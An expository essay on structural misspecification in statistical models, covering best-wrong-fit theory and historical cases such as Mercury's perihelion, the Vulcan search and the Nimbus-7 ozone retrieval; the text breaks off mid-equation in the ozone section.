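# Structural misspecification and the failure to discover true relationships

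## What structural misspecification is

In statistics and machine learning, a model is misspecified when its assumptions do not match the process that produces the data. The misspecification is structural when the model's form is wrong, meaning the variables it contains, the ways they can combine, or the kind of randomness it allows. The standard example is a straight line fitted to a curve, where no choice of slope and intercept will make the line match. With more data, the estimated slope and intercept still settle down and their margins of error narrow, just as they would if the true relationship were a line, so the learner becomes more confident in a wrong answer. The problem has occurred in astronomy, atmospheric science, farming, economics and machine learning, sometimes when existing records already contained evidence of the error.

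A learner here is anyone or anything that draws conclusions from data by adjusting a model, such as a scientist, a statistical procedure or a neural network. Its model class is the set of all hypotheses it can express by varying its parameters (the adjustable numbers). For a learner that fits straight lines, the class is all straight lines. Structural misspecification means that no member of the class matches the process behind the data. Geyer's statistics lecture notes, *5601 Notes* (2003), state this formally. The data have a true probability density $g$, the model contains a density $f_\theta$ for each value of a parameter $\theta$, and $g$ equals none of them.

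Read strictly, that definition covers nearly every model in use. In *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026), the statistician Cosma Shalizi sees very few situations in which anyone should think a model is well specified. It is therefore more useful to ask how far the nearest model in the class is from the truth, and whether that distance matters for the purpose at hand. Statisticians call this nearest model the best wrong fit or the pseudo-true value.

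### A straight line through a parabola

Suppose that $y = x^2$ exactly. An observer draws values of $x$ uniformly from 0 to 1 and fits a straight line by least squares, which means choosing the line with the smallest average squared vertical gap to the points. Shalizi (2024), in *The Truth about Linear Regression*, shows that for any true curve, the best slope is the covariance of $x$ and $y$ divided by the variance of $x$, and the intercept makes the line pass through the two averages. Here the variance of $x$ is $\frac{1}{12}$, and the covariance is $\frac14 - \frac12\cdot\frac13 = \frac{1}{12}$. The slope is therefore 1, the intercept is $\frac13 - \frac12 = -\frac16$, and the best line is $y = x - \frac16$.

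The fit is excellent by the usual measure, R-squared, which is the share of the variance in $y$ that the line accounts for. Here it is 0.94. The residuals (the differences between the observations and the line's predictions) have a pattern, because the line is 1/6 too low at both ends of the range and 1/12 too high in the middle. An observer who looks only at R-squared will not see this pattern. At $x = 3$, the line predicts 2.83, but the true value is 9.

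A second observer samples $x$ between 1 and 2. The best line has slope 3 and an R-squared above 0.99, but it also misses at $x = 3$, where it predicts 6.83. A third observer, sampling between −1 and 1, gets a slope of zero and an R-squared of zero, and might report that $x$ and $y$ are unrelated, although $x$ determines $y$ completely. For evenly spread samples of this parabola, the slope is twice the midpoint of the range. All three observers did the arithmetic correctly, but "How much does $y$ rise per unit of $x$?" has no single answer here, so each observer's answer depends partly on where they sampled.

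Shalizi ran a similar exercise with a square-root curve and a little noise. Lines fitted to three differently placed samples had R-squared values of 0.92, 0.70 and 0.77. A line fitted to all the points had an R-squared of 0.96, even though it was not a good approximation to the curve anywhere. He also gives the best reason to hope that a linear fit is reasonable, which is that a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short range. A narrow sample hides the error for the same reason, and anyone who uses the fitted line to search for the $x$ with the best outcome will soon leave the range where it held.

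*Models as Approximations II* (2016) uses this dependence on sampling to define misspecification. A regression model is well specified, for a given relationship between inputs and response, when its parameters do not depend on where the inputs fall. If the true relationship had been a line, all three observers would have found the same slope.

A missing variable can cause a similar problem that is harder to notice. In another of Shalizi's examples, $y$ is the sum of $x$, a second variable $z$ and slight noise, and the observer never measures $z$. The fitted slope on $x$ was 1.2 when $x$ and $z$ had a correlation of +0.1, and 0.79 when the correlation was −0.1. The spread of $x$ and the effect of $x$ on $y$ were the same in both cases, so an observer who checked only the inputs would have had no warning.

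### Why more data leads to the best wrong fit

"Nearest" needs a measure of distance, and for probability models the natural one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution predicts data drawn from another. Write $p_0$ for the true density and $p_\theta$ for the model's. The divergence is

$$D(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) = E_0\left[\log \frac{p_0(X)}{p_\theta(X)}\right],$$

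where $E_0$ means an average over data that the world really produces. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

Maximum likelihood, the most common way of fitting a model, picks the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable, which is also the value with the highest average log-probability per observation. As the sample grows, this average converges by the law of large numbers to $E_0[\log p_\theta(X)]$, which equals $E_0[\log p_0(X)]$ minus the divergence. The first term does not depend on $\theta$, so in the long run maximizing the likelihood amounts to minimizing the divergence. Maximum likelihood therefore finds the truth if the class contains it, where the divergence is zero, and otherwise finds the best wrong fit, $\theta^*$, where the divergence is as small as possible but still positive.

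Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied the Bayesian case, and Peter Huber independently studied maximum likelihood at about the same time. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, combined this work in a single framework. White also pointed out that the limit may or may not match the true value of the quantity an investigator cares about. For example, a model with the wrong form can still estimate an average correctly.

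A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, which spreads belief over the members of the class, and multiplies it by the likelihood to get a posterior. Each observation shifts the log odds between two members, on average, by the difference in their divergences, so the odds change exponentially with the number of observations. In the parabola example, if $y$ has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the learner assumes a line plus normally distributed noise of that size, the divergence is the mean squared gap between curve and line, divided by twice the noise variance. The least-squares line, which has slope 1, therefore also has the smallest divergence of any line. From even odds, 100 observations will typically favour it over a line of slope 1.1 through the same midpoint by about 65 to 1, and 1,000 observations by about $10^{18}$ to 1. The parabola itself has a prior probability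 of zero, so its posterior probability remains zero whatever the data.

The margins of error also shrink as the sample grows. Geyer shows that the maximum likelihood estimate varies around $\theta^*$ with a variance of roughly $J^{-1}VJ^{-1}/n$, where $n$ is the sample size, $J$ is the expected curvature of the log-likelihood at $\theta^*$ for one observation, and $V$ is the variance of its slope there. Statisticians call this the sandwich formula. In a correct model, $J$ and $V$ are equal, and the formula reduces to the textbook $J^{-1}/n$. In a wrong model they generally differ, but the variance is still divided by $n$, so the standard error still falls with the square root of the sample size.

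For the noiseless parabola on [0,1], the slope's standard error is about $0.32/\sqrt{n}$. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, trace this scatter to the randomness of the inputs. Each sample puts the points at slightly different places on the curve, so each has its own best line, even without noise. The prediction at $x = 3$ has a standard error of about 0.08 with 100 observations and 0.008 with 10,000, but the actual error stays at 6.17. With a hundred times as much data, the same error therefore goes from 76 standard errors to about 760.

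The slope is wrong, and the textbook formula, which assumes the model is correct, would also give the wrong width around it, $0.26/\sqrt{n}$. Buja and colleagues found similar discrepancies in real data when they fitted a linear regression of homelessness on the characteristics of 505 census tracts in Los Angeles. Under the textbook formula, the shares of commercial and industrial property had t-values (estimates divided by their standard errors) of 2.70 and 2.82, well above the conventional threshold of about 2. Under the sandwich formula, the values dropped to 1.86 and 1.53. The sandwich formula correctly measures how precisely the data determine the best line, but it doesn't make that line the true relationship.

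Bayesian intervals have the same weakness. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved that under fairly mild conditions the posterior approaches a narrowing bell curve around the best wrong fit, and that its width can be badly off. Their example is a learner who assumes that observations have a standard deviation of 1 when the real value is something else. If the real value is 3, an interval that supposedly has a 95% chance of holding the mean will hold it about 49% of the time, at any sample size. (The best wrong fit here is the correct mean, so this is also a case of White's point.)

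Learning speed doesn't reveal misspecification either. In *Misspecified Universal Learning*, Vituri and Feder (2026) compared a learner's worst-case prediction loss with that of the best member of its class. The gap was about the same whether or not the class contained the truth. A learner with a small class that excludes the truth approaches the best member of that class about as fast as it would have approached the truth.

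All of this usually holds, but not always. Berk showed that the posterior can end up confined to a set of several points without settling on any one of them. Suppose a learner observes tosses of a fair coin and considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads a quarter of the time and that it does so three quarters of the time. The two are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds for the second hypothesis by three and each tail divides them by three, so the odds depend only on the difference between the number of heads and tails. After 10,000 tosses that difference is typically about 80, which puts the odds near $10^{38}$ to 1 in favour of one of the two. Given enough tosses, the learner will become just as certain of the other, and will keep switching between them forever.

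Another exception is classes that are not convex, meaning that a blend of two members can fall outside the class. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) reviews simulations in which the posterior on such a class settled on a blend of members rather than the single best one. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) shows that the usual convergence holds without the customary smoothness assumptions when the log-likelihood and the log of the prior are both concave in the parameter (shaped like a dome, with no separate peaks). *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) found that the posterior drifts towards the points of least divergence even in models flexible enough to have infinitely many parameters, when the truth lies outside the range that the prior covers.

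### Neighbouring problems

Several other problems also produce wrong answers but need different remedies. The simplest is too little data. A line fitted to three noisy points from a truly linear relationship may have a badly wrong slope, but the model class contains the right answer, and more points will bring the estimate closer to it. Misspecification and too little data can be hard to tell apart in a small sample because noise hides the pattern in the residuals. A specification test that finds nothing wrong does not show that the model is right.

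Overfitting happens when a learner's model class is too flexible for the data. A polynomial of degree nine can pass through any ten points with different $x$ values, so a learner that fits one to ten noisy observations will reproduce the noise and predict poorly between the points. More data helps, as does a penalty on complicated curves. If the model class is too narrow, however, such a penalty makes the predictions worse.

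Non-identifiability means that several hypotheses in the class fit all obtainable data equally well. Shalizi's example is a regression that includes people's weight in pounds and also their mass in kilograms. An effect of 1 per pound and an effect of 2.2 per kilogram give identical predictions, as do infinitely many mixtures of the two, so no amount of such data can show how to divide the effect between the variables. The predictions may still all be right. Similarly, a model can reproduce everything observable while its assumptions about the mechanism are false. Kaido, in *Discussion: Misspecification in Econometrics*, reports the terms statistical misspecification, for a mismatch with the distribution of observable data, and econometric misspecification, for a failure of the underlying assumptions, which the observable data may or may not reveal.

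A learner can also miss the truth when its class contains it, because of inductive bias, the tendency to prefer some hypotheses over others that fit the same data equally well. Suppose a class contains the parabola $y = x^2$ and a curve that follows the parabola up to $x = 1$ and then continues in a straight line. Observations between 0 and 1 cannot distinguish the two. If the learner prefers the straightened curve, a million more observations from that range will not correct it, but a single one at $x = 3$ would. Widening the class would not help either, since the learner needs data from outside the range or a different inductive bias. This failure looks much like misspecification because the predictions are good but the recovered law is wrong. With a model as flexible as a neural network, it can be hard to tell which of the two has happened.

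### Why structure cannot simply be dropped

Assuming no form does not solve the problems that a wrong form causes, as a counting argument shows. Suppose a learner must predict one yes-or-no property of an object from the answers to ten yes-or-no questions about it. There are 1,024 possible sets of answers. If the learner has seen the property for 1,000 of them, the other 24 can take $2^{24}$ patterns, nearly 17 million, all consistent with what it has seen. For any one of the 24, exactly half the patterns have a yes. So whatever rule the learner follows, its score averaged over all the patterns is 12 out of 24, the same as a coin toss would average.

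This is a simple case of the no-free-lunch theorem, general versions of which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. It implies that a learner that beats chance on unseen cases does so because it favours some patterns over others and the world happens to fit those patterns. A learner with no assumptions has only the cases it has already seen to go on. The theorem does not imply that all methods do equally well in practice, because it averages over every conceivable pattern with equal weight, and the actual world is far more regular than that.

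Loosening the assumptions, even when possible, can make predictions worse. Statisticians split prediction error into bias, the systematic gap between the average fit and the truth, and variance, the scatter of fits from one sample to the next. For the earlier parabola on [0,1], the best line has an average squared bias of 1/180. A fitted quadratic has no bias, but it needs one more parameter, which adds about $0.25/n$ to the variance when the noise is heavy, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The added variance equals the line's squared bias at 45 observations. With fewer observations, the line predicts better on average within the sampled range, even though its form is wrong. The quadratic predicts better at every larger sample size, since the bias of a misspecified model, as Kaido notes, does not vanish as the sample grows.

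A simple model can be a sensible choice even when its users know it is false. It becomes a problem when the sample is now much too large to justify that simplicity, or when someone applies the model outside its range or treats its parameters as facts about the world.

### Theories as model classes

A scientific theory can also be seen as a model class. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, defines a set of possible motions, and astronomers fit the masses, positions and speeds of the bodies to observations. An anomaly, which is an observation or pattern that the accepted model does not predict, corresponds to a persistent residual.

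The comparison is only approximate. Few theories assign a probability to every possible observation, so "closest to the truth" seldom has the exact meaning that the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives it. The borders of the class are also vague, because scientists can revise some assumptions without giving up the theory. They need these extra assumptions, called auxiliary hypotheses, to get predictions from the theory. Examples are the presence of an unseen planet or the accuracy of an instrument. Each revision enlarges the class a little. Scientists can also abandon a class and invent another, which a line-fitting procedure cannot do.

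The theorems above also differ from scientific practice in taking the data as given. Investigators choose what to measure, which readings to trust and what to record, partly based on what they already believe. Philosophers of science call observation theory-laden when its content or selection depends on what the observer already assumes. Even reading a thermometer assumes something about how the liquid in the tube expands. Most of this dependence is harmless, and science could not proceed without it. But when a wrong assumption shapes the data, investigators may never get usable evidence against it, so the error can last much longer.

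Contrary evidence can fail to correct a misspecified model in four ways. Investigators may adjust a parameter or an auxiliary hypothesis to fit the evidence, so that the anomaly seems explained. They may discard it as error, assuming that a reading so far from expectation must come from a faulty instrument or a slip. They may not record it, because nobody thinks the variable is worth noting. Or the evidence may never be generated, because a learner's beliefs guide its actions and its actions determine what it observes. Economists have analysed this last case mathematically, for example in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019).

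## Mercury's orbit and the planet Vulcan

In the 1820s and 1830s, Uranus drifted away from the path predicted in tables by the French astronomer Alexis Bouvard, who had calculated them from Newton's law of gravitation and the pull of the known planets. *The advance of Mercury's perihelion* (Berche and Medina, 2024) reprints the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier's list of the explanations then in circulation. Some people blamed resistance from the ether, a fluid thought to fill space. Others proposed a large satellite, an undiscovered planet, or a law of gravitation that became inexact so far from the Sun.

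Le Verrier kept Newton's law of gravitation and assumed an undiscovered planet. Astronomers normally calculated a disturbance from the mass and position of the planet causing it. Le Verrier instead used the residuals in Uranus's motion to calculate the mass and position of a body that would produce them. In September 1846, Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within 1° of the predicted place, on the night Le Verrier's letter arrived. John Couch Adams in England had earlier made a similar prediction that was off by about 10°.

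Newton's theory doesn't specify how many planets there are, so the number was an auxiliary hypothesis that astronomers could correct without changing his law of gravitation. Thirteen years later, Le Verrier proposed the same kind of correction for Mercury, but this time the error was in the law.

### An extra 38 arcseconds a century

Under Newton's law of gravity, a lone planet would trace the same ellipse around the Sun forever, and its perihelion (the point closest to the Sun) would not move. The other planets pull on Mercury and slowly turn its ellipse. By modern calculations, they should advance its perihelion by about 532 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Venus accounts for 278 of these, Jupiter for 154 and the Earth for 90.

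Sheehan and Misch (2016), in *A special centennial*, describe how seriously Le Verrier took small errors. His tables predicted Mercury's transit of May 1845, when the planet crossed the face of the Sun, to within 16 seconds. Earlier tables had missed transits by hours, and in 1707 by a day. But Le Verrier lost confidence in his tables because of the 16-second error and withdrew them while the printers were setting the type. He returned to the problem in 1849 and published his results in 1859.

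Le Verrier relied mainly on transits observed between 1661 and 1848. According to *On the first determination of Mercury's perihelion advance* (2011), he fitted one steady drift to the November transits and another to the May transits. The two drifts determined only a combination of the perihelion's extra motion and the change in the orbit's eccentricity (how elongated it is). He used 397 other observations from Paris to justify neglecting the change in eccentricity. That left an advance of 38.3 arcseconds a century beyond the 527 he had calculated from the planets. Without this extra advance, errors of several minutes remained, and *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017) reports that he could not believe observers as experienced as Lalande and Cassini had made them.

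If Le Verrier had treated the perihelion's motion as a free parameter, he could have fitted the transits almost perfectly and seen no anomaly. The anomaly appeared only because the planets' masses, which astronomers could estimate from other evidence, determined what the motion should be. A Venus about 14% heavier would have explained the missing 38 arcseconds, but it would also have disturbed the Earth's motion too much.

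The anomaly was so small that it would take more than 4,000 years to shift Mercury's perihelion by the apparent width of the Moon. But better data made it clearer. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb repeated the analysis of the transits in 1882 and raised the figure to 43 arcseconds. In *The Elements of the Four Inner Planets* (1895), he combined transits with about 62,000 other observations of the Sun and the inner planets. The philosopher George Smith notes in *Closing the Loop* that the discrepancy was now 29 times its probable error, the margin that an error has an even chance of exceeding. That is about 20 standard errors, far too many to be due to chance.

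### The search for Vulcan

In September 1859, Le Verrier proposed that unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit was turning the ellipse. The matter had to move the perihelion without noticeably disturbing Venus, the Earth or the tilt of Mercury's orbit. He calculated that a single planet at 0.17 of the Earth's distance from the Sun would need roughly Mercury's mass. But he recognized that such a planet would be brighter than Mercury, and that somebody should have noticed it during an eclipse or as it crossed the Sun. So he thought a ring of small bodies was more likely, and asked astronomers to check whether any small sunspots were really planets in transit.

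That December, a country doctor named Edmond Lescarbault wrote to Le Verrier that he had seen a spot moving on the Sun in March. Le Verrier visited him unannounced, questioned him about his instruments and methods, and left convinced. He calculated an orbit with a period of about 20 days and named the planet Vulcan. Another astronomer, Emmanuel Liais, claimed that he had been watching the Sun from Brazil at the same moment and had seen nothing unusual. Nobody saw Lescarbault's planet again, and observers found no such planet during the eclipses of 1860, 1868 and 1869.

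The most promising sightings came from the American eclipse of July 1878. James Watson, who had discovered many asteroids, had memorised the stars near the Sun. His borrowed telescope had no graduated circles for reading positions, so he fitted cardboard ones and marked them in pencil. During totality, which lasted less than three minutes, he saw a reddish star he did not recognise. He ran to ask Newcomb, who was observing nearby, to measure it, but Newcomb was busy measuring another object, which turned out to be an ordinary star. Lewis Swift, in Denver, also reported an unknown star, and at first the two positions seemed to agree.

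Once both men had corrected their figures, the positions no longer matched, so if both were right they had seen four new planets. Christian Peters, a rival of Watson's, argued that pencil marks made hurriedly in poor light were too imprecise to distinguish the supposed planets from two known stars in the constellation Cancer. Most astronomers agreed. The historian Agnes Clerke blamed haste and excitement, and psychologists later studied in the laboratory how expectation affects what people see. Watson spent the last year of his life building an underground telescope to find Vulcan in daylight, and his successor finished it but never saw a star through it.

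The Lick Observatory in California eventually used photography instead of relying on hurried observers. It built wide-field cameras to search for Vulcan and took them to the eclipses of 1901, 1905 and 1908. Cloud and dust hampered the first two attempts. In 1908 the cameras recorded 300 stars, the dimmest about a sixteenth as bright as the faintest star visible to the naked eye. All 300 were already known. The observatory's director declared the search closed, 49 years after Le Verrier's letter.

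Matter spread too finely to photograph remained a possible explanation. Newcomb had tested several versions of this idea in 1895, including a ring inside Mercury's orbit and a cloud of dust like the one that produces the zodiacal light, a faint glow in the sky near the Sun. Only a ring of small planets outside Mercury's orbit fitted the observations, and he called it "too improbable to be accepted". Hugo von Seeliger revived the dust explanation in 1896 and, according to Sheehan and Misch, persuaded Newcomb that it could reconcile Mercury's orbit with Newton's law.

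### Changing the exponent

In 1894 another American astronomer, Asaph Hall, tried adjusting the law itself in *A Suggestion in the Theory of Mercury*. Newton's force falls off as $1/r^2$, where $r$ is the distance. Hall calculated that an exponent of 2.00000016 instead of 2 would produce an advance of 43 arcseconds a century.

The calculation starts from the equation for an orbit. Let $u = 1/r$, let $\varphi$ be the angle the planet has travelled around the Sun, and let $h$ be its angular momentum per unit of mass. With $G$ for the gravitational constant and $M$ for the Sun's mass, Newton's law gives

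$$\frac{d^2u}{d\varphi^2} + u = \frac{GM}{h^2}.$$

In the solution, $u$ oscillates regularly around an average value of $1/p$. The length $p$ equals $a(1-e^2)$, where $a$ is half the long axis of the ellipse and $e$ is its eccentricity. The oscillation repeats every $2\pi$ radians (one full turn), so the planet always reaches perihelion in the same direction.

If the exponent is $2+\delta$, the right-hand side becomes proportional to $u^\delta$. For a small swing $w$ around the average, the equation is then approximately

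$$\frac{d^2w}{d\varphi^2} + (1-\delta)\,w = 0.$$

A swing now takes $2\pi/\sqrt{1-\delta}$ radians, or about $2\pi + \pi\delta$, so the perihelion moves forward by $\pi\delta$ in each orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, so an advance of 43 arcseconds a century is 0.104 arcseconds an orbit, or $5.02\times10^{-7}$ radians. Dividing by $\pi$ gives $\delta = 1.6\times10^{-7}$. Hall got the same value from a formula that the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in 1873.

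Hall fitted one constant to one number, so a match was guaranteed, and the new exponent had to be tested on other orbits. Hall expected any flaw in Newton's law to appear first in fast-moving bodies such as Mercury and the Moon. The Moon goes round the Earth about 1,337 times a century, and the same $\delta$ would turn its orbit by about 138 extra arcseconds in that time. Sheehan and Misch note that the Moon's motion was inconsistent with this change.

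Other physicists tried forces that depended on speed as well as distance. *On the origin of the anomalous precession of Mercury's perihelion* reviews several of these forces. A law borrowed from Wilhelm Weber's theory of electricity produced about 14 of the 43 arcseconds, and one based on Bernhard Riemann's produced 28. Maurice Lévi found a force law that gave the whole amount by purely formal manipulation, and in 1898 a German schoolteacher, Paul Gerber, also matched it exactly. By the end of the century there were several ways to get 43 arcseconds, so getting the right number was not enough to show a law was true.

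### Changing the structure

Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in November 1915, replaces the gravitational force with the curvature of space and time. For a planet orbiting the Sun, the equation acquires a new term:

$$\frac{d^2u}{d\varphi^2} + u = \frac{GM}{h^2} + \frac{3GM}{c^2}u^2,$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. No choice of masses or starting positions will make Newton's equation for a lone planet produce this term. A small swing around the average now obeys the equation for Hall's law, with $6GM/(c^2p)$ in place of $\delta$. The advance per orbit is $\pi$ times that quantity:

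$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi GM}{c^2a(1-e^2)}.$$

This shortcut assumes a nearly circular orbit, but Berche and Medina derive the same formula for an ellipse like Mercury's. For the Sun, $GM/c^2$ is 1.477 kilometres. Mercury's $a$ is 57.91 million kilometres and its $e$ is 0.2056, so $a(1-e^2)$ is 55.46 million kilometres. The advance per orbit is therefore $6\pi \times 1.477/55{,}460{,}000$, or $5.02\times10^{-7}$ radians, which is 0.104 arcseconds. Over 415 orbits this comes to 43.0 arcseconds.

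Hall's $\delta$ therefore equals $6GM/(c^2p)$ for Mercury, but it is not a constant of nature. The same expression gives about $0.6\times10^{-7}$ for the Earth's orbit around the Sun. For the Moon's orbit, $M$ is the Earth's mass instead of the Sun's, and the result is more than 2,000 times smaller than Hall's value. Hall had in effect measured the size of a missing term at Mercury's distance from the Sun and applied that value everywhere.

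The table compares the two laws. All the figures are advances in arcseconds a century beyond what Newton's law predicts.

| Planet | Hall's exponent | General relativity | Observed, as Einstein quoted it in 1915 | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43 | 43.0 | 45 ± 5 | 43.1 ± 0.5 |
| Venus | 17 | 8.6 | – | 8.4 ± 4.8 |
| Earth | 10 | 3.8 | 11 | 5.0 ± 1.2 |
| Mars | 5.5 | 1.4 | 9 | – |

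For the Earth and Mars, Hall's exponent fit the observations available in 1915 better than general relativity did. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (2021), which translates Einstein's paper, shows that he knew his theory did not match these observations but gave the mismatch little weight. He argued that both planets' orbits are so nearly circular that astronomers could not locate their perihelia reliably. He was right to attribute the mismatch to observational error. Later measurements brought the Earth's figure down to about 5, and Smith describes Newcomb's discrepancy for Mars as much too large.

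Every quantity in Einstein's formula came from other measurements, so he had not adjusted anything to get 43 arcseconds. But he had the answer in mind, having told a friend in 1907 that he hoped to explain Mercury's motion. Stronger support came from predictions of effects nobody had yet measured. The theory implied that starlight passing the Sun should bend by 1.7 arcseconds, and British expeditions confirmed this at the eclipse of May 1919. Decades later, astronomers found a pair of massive stars whose orbit turns by 4.23° a year, in agreement with the theory.

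Combining special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory of motion at high speeds, with Newton's force of gravity accounts for only a sixth of the anomaly. Berche and Medina find that general relativity changes the other planets' contribution by a negligible amount, so Newton's 532 arcseconds remain and the new term adds 43. Newton's law therefore predicted more than nine-tenths of the turning of Mercury's orbit despite having the wrong form. In recent experiments, neural networks trained on orbits have similarly made good predictions without learning the correct law.

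### Duhem's problem

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem explained in the early twentieth century why such failures are hard to diagnose. A prediction rests on auxiliary hypotheses as well as on the theory, so its failure shows that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which one. Smith lists thirteen possible sources of a mismatch between a calculated and an observed orbit, including poor data, instrument bias, wrong masses, neglected forces and a false law of gravity.

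Astronomers have traced discrepancies between the planets' predicted and observed motions to several causes. In 1846 they traced Uranus's to an undiscovered planet, Neptune. Mercury's arose because Newton's law of gravitation was inaccurate. Further discrepancies in Uranus's motion led twentieth-century astronomers to search for a tenth planet, until Myles Standish showed in 1993 that a better value for Neptune's mass, with some adjustment of Uranus's orbit, removed them. Newcomb had also found a discrepancy in the tilt of Venus's orbit, about three times its probable error, which at least one physicist, Harold Jeffreys, cited as evidence against general relativity. It disappeared when R. L. Duncombe recalculated the orbit in the 1950s, though he could not find out why.

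Duhem hoped that scientists' "good sense" would tell them when to give up a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* argues that this hope offers little help, since the same reasoning succeeded for Neptune and failed for Vulcan. Larry Laudan's *Demystifying Underdetermination* argues instead that a change that rescues a hypothesis can be logically possible and still unreasonable. An astronomer in 1908 could have insisted that Vulcan was perfectly transparent. No observation would have contradicted this, but there was no reason to believe it. Duhem's argument shows that a single failed prediction cannot refute a hypothesis, but Laudan is right that many failures, each needing its own excuse, can come close to doing so.

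### Kuhn and Lakatos on anomalies

Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), observed that scientists nearly always work with some known anomalies. They treat these as puzzles to solve within the accepted theory, and failure to solve one usually counts against the scientist rather than the theory. Anomalies sometimes accumulate or become so troublesome that they produce a crisis, but even then scientists don't abandon a theory until they have another to replace it.

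This describes Mercury well, since astronomers knew of the anomaly for 56 years and few seriously doubted Newton because of it. Kuhn used the case as an example, and pointed out that Mercury did not cause the crisis that led to relativity. His account is less useful to someone in Le Verrier's position, because Neptune and Vulcan both looked like ordinary puzzles when Le Verrier proposed them. Kuhn also held that rival theories bring partly different standards of success, so evidence alone cannot decide between them. *Newton's Methodology and Mercury's Perihelion Before and After Einstein* (2022) disputes this, arguing that Newton's own standards favour Einstein's theory. Mercury partly supports that argument, because supporters of both theories agreed that a theory of gravity ought to explain the 43 arcseconds.

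In 1970, Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge the repairs. He described science as a series of research programmes, each with a hard core that its supporters protect (here, Newton's laws) and a belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they are willing to change. A change is progressive if it predicts something new and observers confirm at least some of it. A programme degenerates when its supporters only patch it to fit facts they already know. Lakatos imagined an astronomer who defends Newton's laws by explaining a planet's odd motion with an unseen planet, then proposes a dust cloud that hides it, then a magnetic field that disturbs the instruments. Newton's defenders had similarly proposed a planet, then a ring, then dust to explain Mercury's orbit.

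By this test, Neptune and Vulcan were equally good proposals at first, because each told astronomers where to look for a new object. Galle's observation confirmed Neptune, while the Vulcan proposal gradually failed. The rings, dust and altered exponent proposed after Vulcan predicted little that anyone could confirm. General relativity was progressive because it predicted the bending of starlight, even on a strict reading that gives no credit for explaining an already known anomaly. However, Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, so his test can be used to assess a programme's record so far but not to decide when to abandon it.

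Smith draws a similar standard from astronomers' practice. They explained a residual by finding a physical source for it, and that source had to have other effects they could check. Neptune had to be visible in a telescope as well as pull on Uranus, and Vulcan had to be visible during eclipses and when it crossed the Sun. For Smith, the real test of Newton's law was whether astronomers could find such sources, and the law eventually failed that test with Mercury.

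### Whether Le Verrier was unreasonable

In 1859 Le Verrier had good reasons to keep Newton's law. *The Reception of Newton's Principia* (2015) recounts that in the 1740s the slow turning of the Moon's orbit seemed to require a different law, until Alexis Clairaut showed in 1749 that a more careful calculation of the Sun's pull explained it. In 1787 Pierre-Simon Laplace attributed a gradual speeding-up of the Moon to a slow change in the shape of the Earth's orbit. Adams had shown by the 1850s that this explained only about half of the effect, but physicists later attributed the rest to the tides, which slow the Earth's rotation, so the law of gravity again did not need to change. The discovery of Neptune was the law's most recent success. Nobody had a rival law that did as well, and the theory that eventually explained Mercury's orbit depended on physics that did not yet exist.

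He also handled the evidence carefully in 1859. He did not dismiss the old transits as mistakes, he published the discrepancy, he raised the main objection to a single planet himself, and he told other astronomers how to look for the matter he proposed. His hypothesis was wrong, but it was reasonable and could be falsified.

Le Verrier's later judgment is harder to defend. After one visit to Lescarbault, he gave up his objection that a planet heavy enough to explain Mercury's motion would be too bright to miss. Each failed search after that should have lowered his confidence. A single cloudy eclipse or missed transit meant little, since observers had only minutes to look and did not know exactly where Vulcan would be, but by the 1870s searches had failed repeatedly. He still believed in Vulcan when he died in 1877, the year before Watson's sighting.

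## The Antarctic ozone hole in the satellite data

Astronomers could see Mercury's anomaly as soon as they compared their observations with a calculation. But an ozone satellite records only the brightness of ultraviolet light, and a computer program has to make assumptions about the atmosphere to turn that brightness into an amount of ozone. In October 1983, NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite flew over the area of severe ozone loss above Antarctica that scientists now call the ozone hole. The program's assumptions did not allow for so little ozone, so it marked many of the readings as possible errors. British scientists measuring ozone from the ground were the first to announce the loss in a major journal, in May 1985.

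The NASA scientists who processed the data give a different account from the one often found in textbooks, in which software threw away the discovery. Evidence from the time supports part of the scientists' account.

### How Nimbus-7 measured ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen that absorbs ultraviolet light from the Sun. Most of it is in the stratosphere, the layer of air roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up. Scientists use Dobson units to measure the total amount of ozone above a place. One unit is enough ozone to form a pure layer 0.01 millimetres thick at standard temperature and pressure. A typical amount is about 300 units, which would form a layer 3 millimetres thick.

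Nimbus-7, launched in October 1978, carried two ultraviolet instruments. The Solar Backscatter Ultraviolet instrument (SBUV) looked straight down, while the Total Ozone Mapping Spectrometer (TOMS) scanned from side to side to map the sunlit Earth every day. *User's Guide for the Total-Ozone Mapping Spectrometer (TOMS) Instrument First-Year Ozone-T Data* (Fleig, Klenk and colleagues, 1982) explains the method. Sunlight passes down through the ozone, and the denser air, clouds and ground below reflect some of it back to the satellite. Ozone absorbs short ultraviolet wavelengths more strongly than longer ones, so more ozone makes the short wavelengths dimmer relative to the longer ones.

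TOMS measured six wavelengths. Ozone does not absorb the two longest, so they showed how reflective the scene was. The program compared the other four in pairs. For each wavelength $\lambda$ it calculated

$$N_\lambda = -100\log_{10}\frac{I_\lambda}{F_\lambda},$$

where $I$ is the brightness of the reflected light and $F$ is that of the incoming sunlight. Each tenfold drop in reflected light adds 100 to $N$. If scattering within the ozone layer is ignored, the difference between the two members of a pair is roughly

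$$N_1 - N_2 \approx 100\,(k_1 - k_2)\,\Omega S + \text{constant},$$

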